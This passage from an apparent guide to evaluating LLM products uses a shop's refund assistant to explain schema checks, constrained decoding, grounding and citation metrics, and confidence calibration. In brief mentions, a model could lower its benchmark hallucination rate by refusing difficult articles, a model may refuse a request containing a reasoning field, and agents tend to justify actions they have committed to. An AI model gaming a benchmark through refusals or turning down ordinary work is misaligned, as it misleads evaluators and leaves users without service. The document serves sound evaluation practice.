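Before a refund reaches the payment system, the assistant's parser checks the model's JSON against a schema, which specifies the fields, types and permitted values. The shop's schema has three fields. The action must be "refund", "refuse" or "ask" (for more information), the amount must be a number that is 0 or higher, and the confidence must be between 0 and 1. An output that meets these requirements is schema-valid.

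### Five levels

Suppose the shop runs its 200 tasks five times and puts the 1,000 outputs through five checks. Each row of the table counts only outputs that also passed the checks above it.

| Check | How the kettle refund could fail it | Outputs that pass (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses as JSON | The length limit cuts off the closing bracket | 998 |
| The data match the schema | The amount is "40 euros" | 990 |
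| The fields agree with each other | The action is "refuse" but the amount is 40.00 | 975 |
| The values are correct, including the amount | The amount is 400.00 | 940 |
| The action had the intended effect | The payment system times out, and the shop's code sends the refund twice | 900 |

The shop could truthfully report that 99% of its outputs are schema-valid, even though 10% of its trials fail. The schema check finds only 10 of the 100 failures.

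The first three checks need only the output, so code can run them on every live reply. A few lines of code can check that the fields agree: a refund must have an amount above zero, and any other action must have an amount of zero. Checking the values requires a known right answer or the order record to compare against, and checking the effect requires querying the payments database.

### Benchmarks that score the values

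Tests of real models show a similar gap. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema to fill in. On 5,000 records drawn from written text, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.9% of the time. It got 82.5% of the individual values right, but only 48.6% of its records had every value right. Errors in individual fields add up quickly across a record. If four fields are each right 82.5% of the time, independently of one another, all four are right only 46% of the time.

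Some errors would be hard to notice. For example, one model gave a product's target market as "25 to 35" when the meeting transcript said "15 to 35 years". Others were arguably not errors, because the scoring required an exact match and would reject "United States" where the expected answer was "American", so the true accuracy is somewhat higher than the scores suggest. The study comes from JigsawStack, a company that entered its own model.

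Large schemas are much harder to fill. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF documents, leading models produced no valid output for financial reports with 369 fields. The length of the required output predicted failure better than the length of the document. The benchmark also counts omitted values separately from invented ones. The shop should do the same, since a missing amount delays a refund and an invented one makes the refund wrong.

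More outputs can pass the schema even as their values become less accurate. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests extraction from emails, found that changing the prompting strategy shifts errors between structure and values. The candidate release's shorter prompt could do the same, so the shop should compare the two releases at all five levels.

### How constrained decoding works

A prompt can ask for JSON in a certain form, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding makes the software enforce the form while the model is writing. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

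1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which characters may come next at any point.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
3. The software masks every token that would break the grammar, which means setting its probability to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws a token.
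5. It adds the token to the output, updates its position in the grammar and returns to step 2. The model can end the output only when the JSON is complete.

For a permitted token, the rescaling in step 4 is:

new probability = original probability / Z

Z is the total original probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose the model has just written `"amount":` and the candidates for the next token are `40` (60%), `35` (20%), a quotation mark that would begin "40 euros" (15%) and a euro sign (5%). The schema requires a number, so the software masks the quotation mark and the euro sign. Z is then 0.8, and dividing by it raises the probability of `40` to 75% and of `35` to 25%.

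*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't make the correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same. Z is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't lower a probability. But the division also raises the probability of wrong answers that fit the schema. In the example, 20 outputs in 100 would have caused a parser error. With masking, 15 of those become correct refunds and 5 become refunds of the wrong amount, with no error message.

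Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the right answer is 89000 and the model starts to write "89,000". The grammar blocks the comma, so the model adds another zero and ends up with 890000. In the shop's format, a comma ends the field, which could cause a different error. If the model started to write "1,200" for a sofa, the grammar would allow the comma but then require the next field's name, and the customer would get a refund of €1.

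### Where the guarantee stops

Even with constrained decoding, an output is cut off if it reaches the length limit. A model may also refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal may not follow the schema. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's developer documentation, warns that a refusal arrives with the same status code as a successful request. So the developer's code has to check the stated reason for stopping before it parses the output. Claude may also change the capitalization of a value that the schema permits.

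Providers enforce only part of the schema language. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists minimum and maximum values among the supported features, though not for fine-tuned models. Anthropic's service rejects a schema that contains them. Some of Anthropic's software helpers avoid the rejection by moving these limits into the field descriptions, where they are only advice to the model. Most of these helpers then check the reply against the original limits, but one for TypeScript does not, so a developer using it could set a maximum confidence of 1 and still receive a value of 95.

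Other software accepts a schema without fully enforcing it. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of schemas from real projects. On a set of complex schemas, OpenAI's service accepted 9%, and every output it produced for those was valid. XGrammar, an open-source system, accepted 69% but produced valid output for 41% of those. These results date from January 2025, and the open-source systems ran with a very small model. On simple schemas, which are closer to the shop's, XGrammar produced valid output for 93% of those it accepted. The shop should still validate every output with ordinary code.

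The schema can also force the model to invent an answer. OpenAI requires every declared field to be present, and its documentation warns that a model may make up values when the input doesn't fit the schema. If the shop's schema allowed only "refund" and "refuse", a customer who asked where a parcel was would get one or the other. The "ask" action lets the model avoid this, and the shop could also permit a null (empty) amount. The shop's test suite needs tasks where "ask" or a null amount is the right answer.

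### Does a strict format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats could lower scores on reasoning tasks, although they sometimes helped with classification. Will Kurt of dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied the same year that the losses came from inadequate prompts and poorly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts to test Llama 3.1 8B on three of the disputed tasks, and constrained output did at least as well as unconstrained output on all three. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the system. The best results came from Guidance, whose developers also host the benchmark.

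Later studies measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when they answered in JSON. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data format. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

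*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had seen Llama 3.1 8B improve on the same grade-school mathematics benchmark. Differences in the prompts and schemas probably explain much of the discrepancy. Geng and colleagues' schema had a field for reasoning before the answer, which let the model work through the problem first.

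Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models and found that enforcement maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. They counted an answer as wrong if the parser couldn't read it, whereas *The Format Tax* searched the text for an answer when parsing failed. The stricter rule suits the shop because its payment system can't use an unreadable answer. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters. The shop's list of three permitted actions is this kind of constraint.

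The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. In *The Format Tax*, having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), delaying the formatting recovered 80% of the lost performance for a Claude Haiku model and 87% for GPT-4o mini. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids the second call by switching the grammar on partway through a reply, which adds 5 to 20 tokens.

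Current services can do something similar without extra work. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final output, so Claude can reason freely first if the developer turns thinking on. Adding a field for step-by-step reasoning, a common workaround, may now cause Claude to refuse the request. The shop can run an ablation to check whether enforcement reduces the number of correct refunds.

### Lenient parsers, default values and retries

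Developers often make a parser lenient so that small formatting errors don't stop the product. A parser that takes the first number will read "40 euros" correctly but read "2 kettles, 40 euros" as a refund of €2. Default values can do more damage. If the parser sets a missing confidence value to 1, the shop will pay that refund automatically, although the model never stated its confidence. In both cases the log shows a valid output. The shop should store the original text and count how often the parser repairs it.

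How much a retry helps after an invalid output depends on whether the same inputs fail each time. If an input fails with probability f on each independent attempt, the chance that it still fails after r retries is:

f^(r + 1)

Retries fix random failures but not failures that recur on every run. If every task had a 1% chance of an invalid output, one retry would cut the failure rate to 0.01%. Suppose instead that five of the shop's ten invalid outputs are random and the other five come from one task, an order priced in Swiss francs, where the model writes "45 CHF" on all five runs. One retry would fix nearly all the random failures and none of the others, raising the number of valid outputs from 990to about 995. More retries would add cost and delay without fixing the Swiss franc order. Enforcing the schema would make all five of its outputs valid, but the model would probably write 45, and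 the payment system would pay that amount in euros.

Retrying works better when something changes between attempts. If an output hit the length limit, Anthropic recommends a higher limit. For other errors, the shop can include the parser's error message in the second request. But some invalid outputs are useful warnings. A model given an empty order record may write "unknown" as the amount, and if a second request requires a number, the model may invent one. The shop should therefore grade retried outputs separately and report the validity rate on the first attempt alongside the rate after retries.

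Retrying an action can also repeat its effects. For example, if the payment system times out after paying a refund, sending the request again may pay the customer twice. Giving each refund a unique identifier that stays the same on every retry lets the payment system ignore the repeat.

### Tool-call arguments

The returns assistant writes its action at the end of a reply. Many products instead let the model call a tool such as `issue_refund` and supply its arguments, which are also JSON. The same five checks apply, but the grader must also check whether the model should have called a tool at all and, if so, whether it chose the right one. If a customer only asks "How much would I get back?", issuing a refund would be a failure even if the amount were correct.

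Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a strict mode that enforces a tool's schema. Anthropic limits a request to 20 strict tools and suggests reserving the mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems. The product's code still has to validate arguments for the other tools. Even in strict mode, an order number can have the right form but belong to another customer. A shop can prevent this by taking the order number from the customer's session instead of from the model.

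### Schema changes between releases

A new release may change the schema as well as the model. Suppose the candidate release reports amounts in cents, so the €40 kettle refund becomes 4000. If the payment code still reads amounts in euros, it will pay €4,000. Renaming the field can also produce a wrong amount without an error, if the old parser treats a missing amount as zero.

The shop can test for this by running stored outputs from the current release through the candidate's parser, and new outputs through the current parser. It needs both tests if the two versions will run side by side during the rollout. OpenAI recommends generating the schema automatically from the data types in the product's code, or adding an automatic check that flags any edit to the schema or the data types.

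A schema change can also alter the model's behavior. Anthropic adds a description of the expected format to the prompt, so editing the schema changes the prompt. Its service also outputs required fields before optional ones. If the shop had a short explanation field ahead of the action and made it optional, the model would generate the action before the explanation. The shop should rerun the whole suite after a schema change, as it would after editing the prompt.

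## Checking answers against their sources

A schema check covers the JSON but not the reply above it, which might promise a 60-day return period while the JSON orders a perfectly valid refund. A grounding check compares the claims in a reply with the source material the product received. Grounding is only one of four properties that a good reply needs:

- *Grounded* means that the source material supports the reply. If the policy page still gives a 30-day return period but the shop now allows only 14 days, a reply promising 30 days is grounded and wrong.
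- *True* means that the reply matches the facts. A reply may correctly mention that EU law gives buyers a two-year guarantee against faults. If none of the passages mention the guarantee, the claim is true but not grounded.
- *Correctly cited* means that each claim points to a passage that supports it. A reply that gives the right return period but cites the rules on gift cards fails here.
- *Complete* means that the reply contains everything the customer needs. A reply may be accurate and well cited but forget to mention that the order number has to go in the parcel.

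*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) tests whether replies are grounded in their sources rather than whether they are true, because a product with retrieval is supposed to answer from the passages it retrieves. Grounding is also easier to test, since the checker (the model or program that compares claims with evidence) needs only the reply and the sources, while checking truth requires someone who knows the shop's current rules.

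### From reply to verdict

A typical grounding check has five steps.

1. Split the reply into claims. "You'll get the full price back within five working days" contains two, one about the amount and one about the timing. "I'm sorry about your kettle" contains nothing to check.
2. Resolve references, so that each claim makes sense alone. "It takes five working days" becomes "The refund takes five working days". Conditions have to survive this step too. "If the kettle arrived damaged, postage is free" must not turn into "Postage is free".
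3. Select the evidence. To test grounding, this is everything the product received, including the order record. To test citations, it is only the passages that the claim cites.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the reply or the suite.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard to the fourth step. A language model copies out the text that supports a claim, and code confirms that this text appears word for word in the source, which prevents the checker from inventing evidence. Another model call then decides whether the text supports the whole claim.

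FActScore, published in 2023, made the claim-by-claim approach popular. It broke model-written biographies into short facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. RAGAS, from the same year, applied a similar measure to products with retrieval, using the retrieved passages as evidence.

### Support and citation rates

Suppose the shop's search finds four passages:

- A: Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery.
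- B: The shop refunds the full price of items that arrive damaged.
- C: Return postage for damaged items is free. Refunds take up to five working days.
- D: Customers must put the order number inside the parcel.

The assistant replies: "You have 30 days from delivery to return the kettle (A). You'll get the full price back because it arrived damaged (B), and the money will reach you within five working days (B). Return postage is free. We'll also send you a €5 voucher (A)."

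| Claim | Do any passages support it? | Cited passage | Does that passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to return | Yes, A | A | Yes |
| Full price back | Yes, B | B | Yes |
| Money within five working days | Yes, C | B | No |
| Free return postage | Yes, C | None | No citation |
| €5 voucher | No | A | No |

Three rates summarize the table:

claim support rate = supported claims / claims checked = 4/5 = 80%

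citation recall = claims supported by their own citations / claims that need a citation = 2/5 = 40%

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 2/4 = 50%

The reply leaves out the order number, but that doesn't lower any of these rates. To catch omissions, *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) also measures fact recall, the share of facts on an approved list that the output contains. If the shop's expert lists the return period, the refund amount, free postage and the order number as essential, the reply contains three of the four facts, so its fact recall is 75%.

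Definitions vary between studies. The judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if the cited text supports some of a claim's key points, so passage B might be accepted as a citation for the claim about timing. The score also depends on how results are averaged. If one reply has 1 of 2 claims supported and another has 18 of 18, the average of their rates is 75%, but 95% of all the claims are supported. The forensic study pools the counts, which gives long reports more weight.

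### From claims to whole replies

A customer reads the whole reply, and one false promise can do harm however good the rest is. If each claim has an independent probability s of being supported, the chance that all n claims in a reply are supported is:

sⁿ

If 97% of claims are supported, a reply with eight claims is fully supported 78% of the time (0.97⁸), and a reply with three claims is fully supported 91% of the time. Shortening replies therefore raises the share that are fully supported even if the per-claim rate stays the same, so comparing two releases whose replies differ in length requires both the per-claim rate and the share of fully supported replies.

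Claims in the same reply are rarely independent. If the search returns furniture rules for a question about a kettle, several claims in the reply may be wrong together. Errors then cluster in fewer replies, so more than 78% of replies are fully supported. The shop can count the fully supported replies directly instead of using the formula.

### How accurate are the checkers?

MiniCheck, published in 2024, showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 at deciding whether a document supports a claim. The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported, with 29,320 claims from 11 datasets in its test set. The benchmark scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

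*ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. The best results in November 2026 were only about two points above MiniCheck's. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for their company's system, which combines the verdicts of three models. The best single model on the public leaderboard scored the same. Two of the system's three models, tested alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones.

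Accuracy depends heavily on the material being checked. The combined system scored 91% on one of the 11 datasets and 60% on another. On summaries of full-length news articles, the six single models with the highest averages scored only 64 to 68%. On SciFact, a separate set of scientific claims, MiniCheck scored 50%, which is no better than guessing. The shop therefore has to validate a checker on its own replies, as it would any other judge.

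Checkers also find some errors more easily than others. A claim that the return period is 60 days contradicts passage A, while the €5 voucher isn't mentioned in any passage. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested models on claims about court opinions and found that they had more trouble with the second kind of error. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.2% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 9.6% of those it didn't mention. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the unmentioned claims. The shop's validation set should therefore include many invented details as well as wrong numbers.

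### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 3% of the claims in the assistant's replies are unsupported, and a checker flags 80% of those but also 5% of the supported claims. Among 1,000 claims, it correctly flags 24 of the 30 unsupported ones and wrongly flags about 49 of the 970 supported ones. Only about a third of its roughly 73 flags are correct.

In general, if a share b of claims is unsupported, and the checker catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest:

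share of alarms that are right = bc / [ bc + (1 − b)f ]

The 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because it applies to 97% of the claims. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of claims in a reply. If false alarms are independent, a fully supported reply with eight claims has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of triggering at least one, so a shop that blocked every flagged reply would block about a third of its good replies of that length.

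Real checkers can do worse. Hobbs and Hinson measured rates of 67% for catching unsupported claims and 89% for passing supported ones. At those rates, if 3% of claims were unsupported, about one alarm in six would be right. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a checker on 6,921 claims, of which people had marked 1,206 (17%) as unsupported. The checker caught 86% of those, but only 40% of the 2,584 claims it flagged were unsupported. With the same error rates and 3% of claims unsupported, about 9% of its alarms would be right.

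The study's system then tries to repair the claims it flags, most of which needed no repair. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) separately counts "phantom refutations", cases where a checker rejects a correct claim and the system rewrites it. The shop should measure how often repairs make a good reply worse before it automates them.

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms can be worth missing some errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on real scientific peer reviews containing 20 invented statements. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model found all 20 but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 with a rate of 0.3%. If 3% of claims were unsupported, about 12% of the Qwen model's alarms would flag real errors, compared with 90% of Claude's. With only 20 errors in the test, the difference in detection rates is uncertain.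 The Qwen model would still suit a team that has enough people to check every alarm.

Hobbs and Hinson's system reduces false alarms by counting evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 percentage points fewer of the unsupported ones.

Reading the alarms reveals how many are false, but not how many errors the checker missed. To estimate that, someone has to read a sample of the claims it accepted. The cardiology study's experts read 100 of these and deliberately included extra claims that a second judge had disputed. Disputed claims made up 11 of the 100, but only 11 in 300 of all accepted claims. The study therefore weighted the two groups by their true shares:

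miss rate = (289/300) × error rate among undisputed claims + (11/300) × error rate among disputed claims

Ignoring the weights would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

### Grounding benchmarks

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether long answers are supported by a given document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, law and medicine, and told the model to use only the document provided. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim in the response, and a single unsupported claim fails the response. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Responses that avoid the question also fail. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for the reasons revenue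 fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarize more than 7,700 articles and scores each summary with its own detection model. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the detector flags as unfaithful. Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate and reports them separately, because a model could otherwise improve its rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles.

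The two benchmarks disagree about which models are best:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score (higher is better) | Vectara hallucination rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 5.6% |

GPT-4.1 has the lowest hallucination rate of the three on Vectara's test but is far behind on FACTS. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Vectara limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length. FACTS calls for long answers, which contain more claims that could be unsupported, and it penalizes evasive answers. The shop's replies are short but have to answer the customer's question, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a model.

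Newer models don't reliably do better. Hobbs and Hinson report that on Vectara's leaderboard of October 22, 2026, the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%. All four did worse than GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

The judges' errors also make their scores harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The published rates imply that people rated 252 of these as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The Gemini judge correctly flagged 33 of the 68 and wrongly flagged 42 of the 252, while the GPT-5 judge correctly flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 69. Calling every response grounded would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the Gemini judge and 72% for the GPT-5 judge, but it would have missed all 68 ungrounded responses.

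If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%. The best score, 74.2%, therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of that model's responses contain unsupported claims. The error rates may differ between models, so correcting for them could also change the ranking.

### Citations in research agents

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The share of claims supported by the cited page was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to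 a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct.

More searching seemed to make the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload.

The method of pairing claims with citations may contribute to these low figures. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model writes two sentences of its own analysis and then a correctly cited fact, those two sentences can count as unsupported claims. If longer research leads to longer passages between citations, part of the decline could come from this pairing rule.

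Other tests give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another where the best system reached only 65% on citation quality. Readers can't compare these percentages without knowing how each test pairs claims with citations and what counts as support.

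Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall for three open-source research systems on 20 questions and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The two low scores had different causes and would need different fixes. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source, and 95% of its errors were unsupported content. Unsupported content made up about 11% of errors for MS-Agent, which sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages.

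### Finding where the support was lost

An unsupported claim in the shop's reply can have several causes. Jarmak separates failures of availability, retrieval, placement, sufficiency and use. The shop can check for similar failures, provided the transcript records the passages the model received.

The first step is to check whether the policy contains the answer. If a customer asks about returning an opened kettle and no page covers opened items, someone has to write the rule. If the page exists but isn't among the retrieved passages, the search failed. If the search found the page but a length limit cut it off before it reached the prompt, the fault is in the code that assembles the prompt.

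Retrieved passages can be relevant but still not contain enough information to answer the question. For example, the search may find "Unused items may be returned within 30 days" but miss the definition of "unused". To test for this, the shop can show its expert only the message, the order record and the retrieved passages, and ask whether they determine the answer. If they don't, a good reply would be a question or an acknowledgment that information is missing. A confident answer would be a fault in the model's behavior as well as in the search.

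If the evidence was sufficient and reached the model, the model failed to use it properly. Rerunning the task with ideal passages, as in the retrieval ablation, helps confirm this.

Products with several steps need a check at each one. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, some agents search and take notes, and another, the orchestrator, writes the final report. The researchers first tested each agent's output against its own inputs and sorted the errors into four types:

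- The output contains something that the inputs don't support.
- The output relies on input that had no citation.
- The output has no citation, although its input did.
- The output has some of the necessary citations but not all.

They then traced each faulty sentence in the final report backwards. If the orchestrator's sentence was faithful to its inputs and correctly cited, they tested the agent that had written those inputs, and so on until they found an error or reached an original document. Their automated labels matched the human labels on 38 of 50 sentences (76%).

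In AI-Q, the agents that wrote research notes made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences, and the orchestrator did so in 31%. Yet 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, because many faulty notes never reached a report. Fixing only the note-writing agents would therefore have left most of the reports' errors in place.

The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the notes with extracts from the original pages, and these extracts had errors in only 4% of cases. Either change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% without lowering report quality. This is weak evidence of an improvement because the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise.

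### Errors that pass a grounding check

A grounding check passes any answer that its sources support, even if the sources are wrong. For research agents, Anthropic recommends checking separately that the sources are authoritative and that the answer covers a list of key facts. The shop's equivalent is to have someone compare the policy pages with the current rules and remove outdated pages from the search.

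Checking against sources can also miss faulty reasoning. Suppose the assistant correctly quotes the 30-day return period and a delivery date of March 1, then concludes that the customer has until April 5. The deadline is March 31. A checker that looks for a quotation supporting each sentence will find both facts but may never test the conclusion. The *DEEPRUBRIC* prompt, for example, does not require a citation for a summary that follows cited claims. The shop should check conclusions as well as the facts they rest on.

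The check also can't show whether the model used the passage it cites. Some products write the answer first and search for matching sources afterwards. If the assistant answers from general knowledge of how shops work, and the code then attaches passage A, the citation is correct and the customer can verify the claim. But if the shop later changes its return period, the assistant may keep giving the old one.

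The shop can test for this with a perturbation, changing "30 days" to "45 days" in every passage the model receives and rerunning the task. If the reply still gives 30 days, the model is not relying on the policy, even if its earlier citations looked good.

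## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The returns assistant attaches a confidence figure to every action, and the shop's code uses it to decide whether to act or pass the case to a person. This works only if the figure is calibrated, meaning the assistant is right about as often as the figure indicates. For example, about 95% of the refunds marked 0.95 should be correct. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this requirement for weather forecasters in 1982. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain.

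### When automation pays

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop €40 and a human review costs €4. If a refund has probability p of being right, paying it automatically costs €40 × (1 − p) on average. Automation is cheaper than review when p is above this threshold:

threshold = 1 − cost of a review / cost of an error = 1 − 4/40 = 90%

The shop pays refunds automatically at a stated confidence of 0.95 or higher. How much margin this leaves depends on how often those refunds are right. If 95% were right, errors would cost an average of €2 per refund. If cases marked 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, errors cost an average of €6 per refund, and having a person review all of those cases would be cheaper.

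The threshold rises with the amount at stake, reaching 99.7% for a €1,200 sofa. It falls if reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 2% of the €40 cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is €4.80, and automation is cheaper above 88%. Asking the customer a question may be cheaper than either automation or review, but it helps only when the customer has the missing information.

### Where the number comes from

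The software that runs a model can report the probability of each token, so the shop could use the probability of the word "refund" in the action field. This adds almost no cost, but some providers don't release the probabilities, and constrained decoding inflates them by masking other tokens. If the model has already reasoned its way to a refund, the word "refund" will also have a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong. Training can also make the probabilities less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a 2023 chart showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning.

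The shop asks the model to state its confidence as a number, which can be done with any model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking, and in all three the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. The numbers still helped to rank cases by how likely they were to succeed. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. The shop's JSON puts the confidence after the action, so its figures may have the same problem. The shop could test whether asking in a separate call gives better figures.

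The shop could also run the assistant several times on the same message and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If four of five runs choose a full refund, the confidence in that answer is 80%. This multiplies the cost, and errors that the assistant makes consistently get high confidence.

A separate predictor is a small statistical model trained on past cases with known outcomes. Its inputs might include the type of item, whether the order lookup worked, and the assistant's stated confidence. It needs many labeled cases, and the shop would have to retrain it when the assistant changes.

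Developers can instead use task outcomes to train the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent in text-based environments. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A score like this could help the shop choose cases for review, but it wouldn't help much in choosing the best of five attempts.

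### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose the assistant uses only three confidence levels on the 200 tasks and gets 180 right (all figures invented):

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 80 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks:

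ECE = 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.9 points

Some leaderboards instead report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and the RMS error here is 8.5 points.

Most models state many different confidence values, so a team has to group them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0. That bin would combine the table's first two rows and hide that all of its errors were marked 0.95. Narrower bins hold fewer tasks, so they can show large gaps by chance. For 20 tasks with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 11 points, so the 15-point gap in the last row is weak evidence of miscalibration. For 100 tasks at 95%, it is about 2 points, so the 10-point gap is almost certainly real.

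The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For these 200 tasks it is 0.0898. Grouping the tasks by stated confidence splits it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps: 0.4 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.0073. It is zero for perfect calibration.
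- Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall 90%: 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.0075. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0900.

Suppose the assistant had stated 0.90 on every task. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the shop could not tell safe cases from risky ones. Its resolution would also be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.0900, almost the same as before. For this reason, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a better Brier score is not by itself evidence of better calibration.

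### How well confidence sorts cases

A risk-coverage curve measures sorting directly. Coverage is the share of cases the product handles by itself, and risk is the share of those that it gets wrong. The shop starts with the most confident cases and lowers the threshold step by step. Assuming that every error costs €40 and every review €4, the results are:

| Cases handled automatically | Coverage | Risk | Cost of errors and reviews |
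|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | €800 |
| 0.99 only | 40% | 0% | €480 |
| 0.95 and above | 90% | 8.3% | €680 |
| All | 100% | 10% | €800 |

The shop's current rule costs €680, and raising the threshold to 0.99 would save €200. If the assistant gave every case a confidence of 0.90, the shop would have to automate all cases or none, and either would cost €800.

AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The assistant scores 0.75, and one that always stated 0.90 would score 0.5.

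### Recalibration

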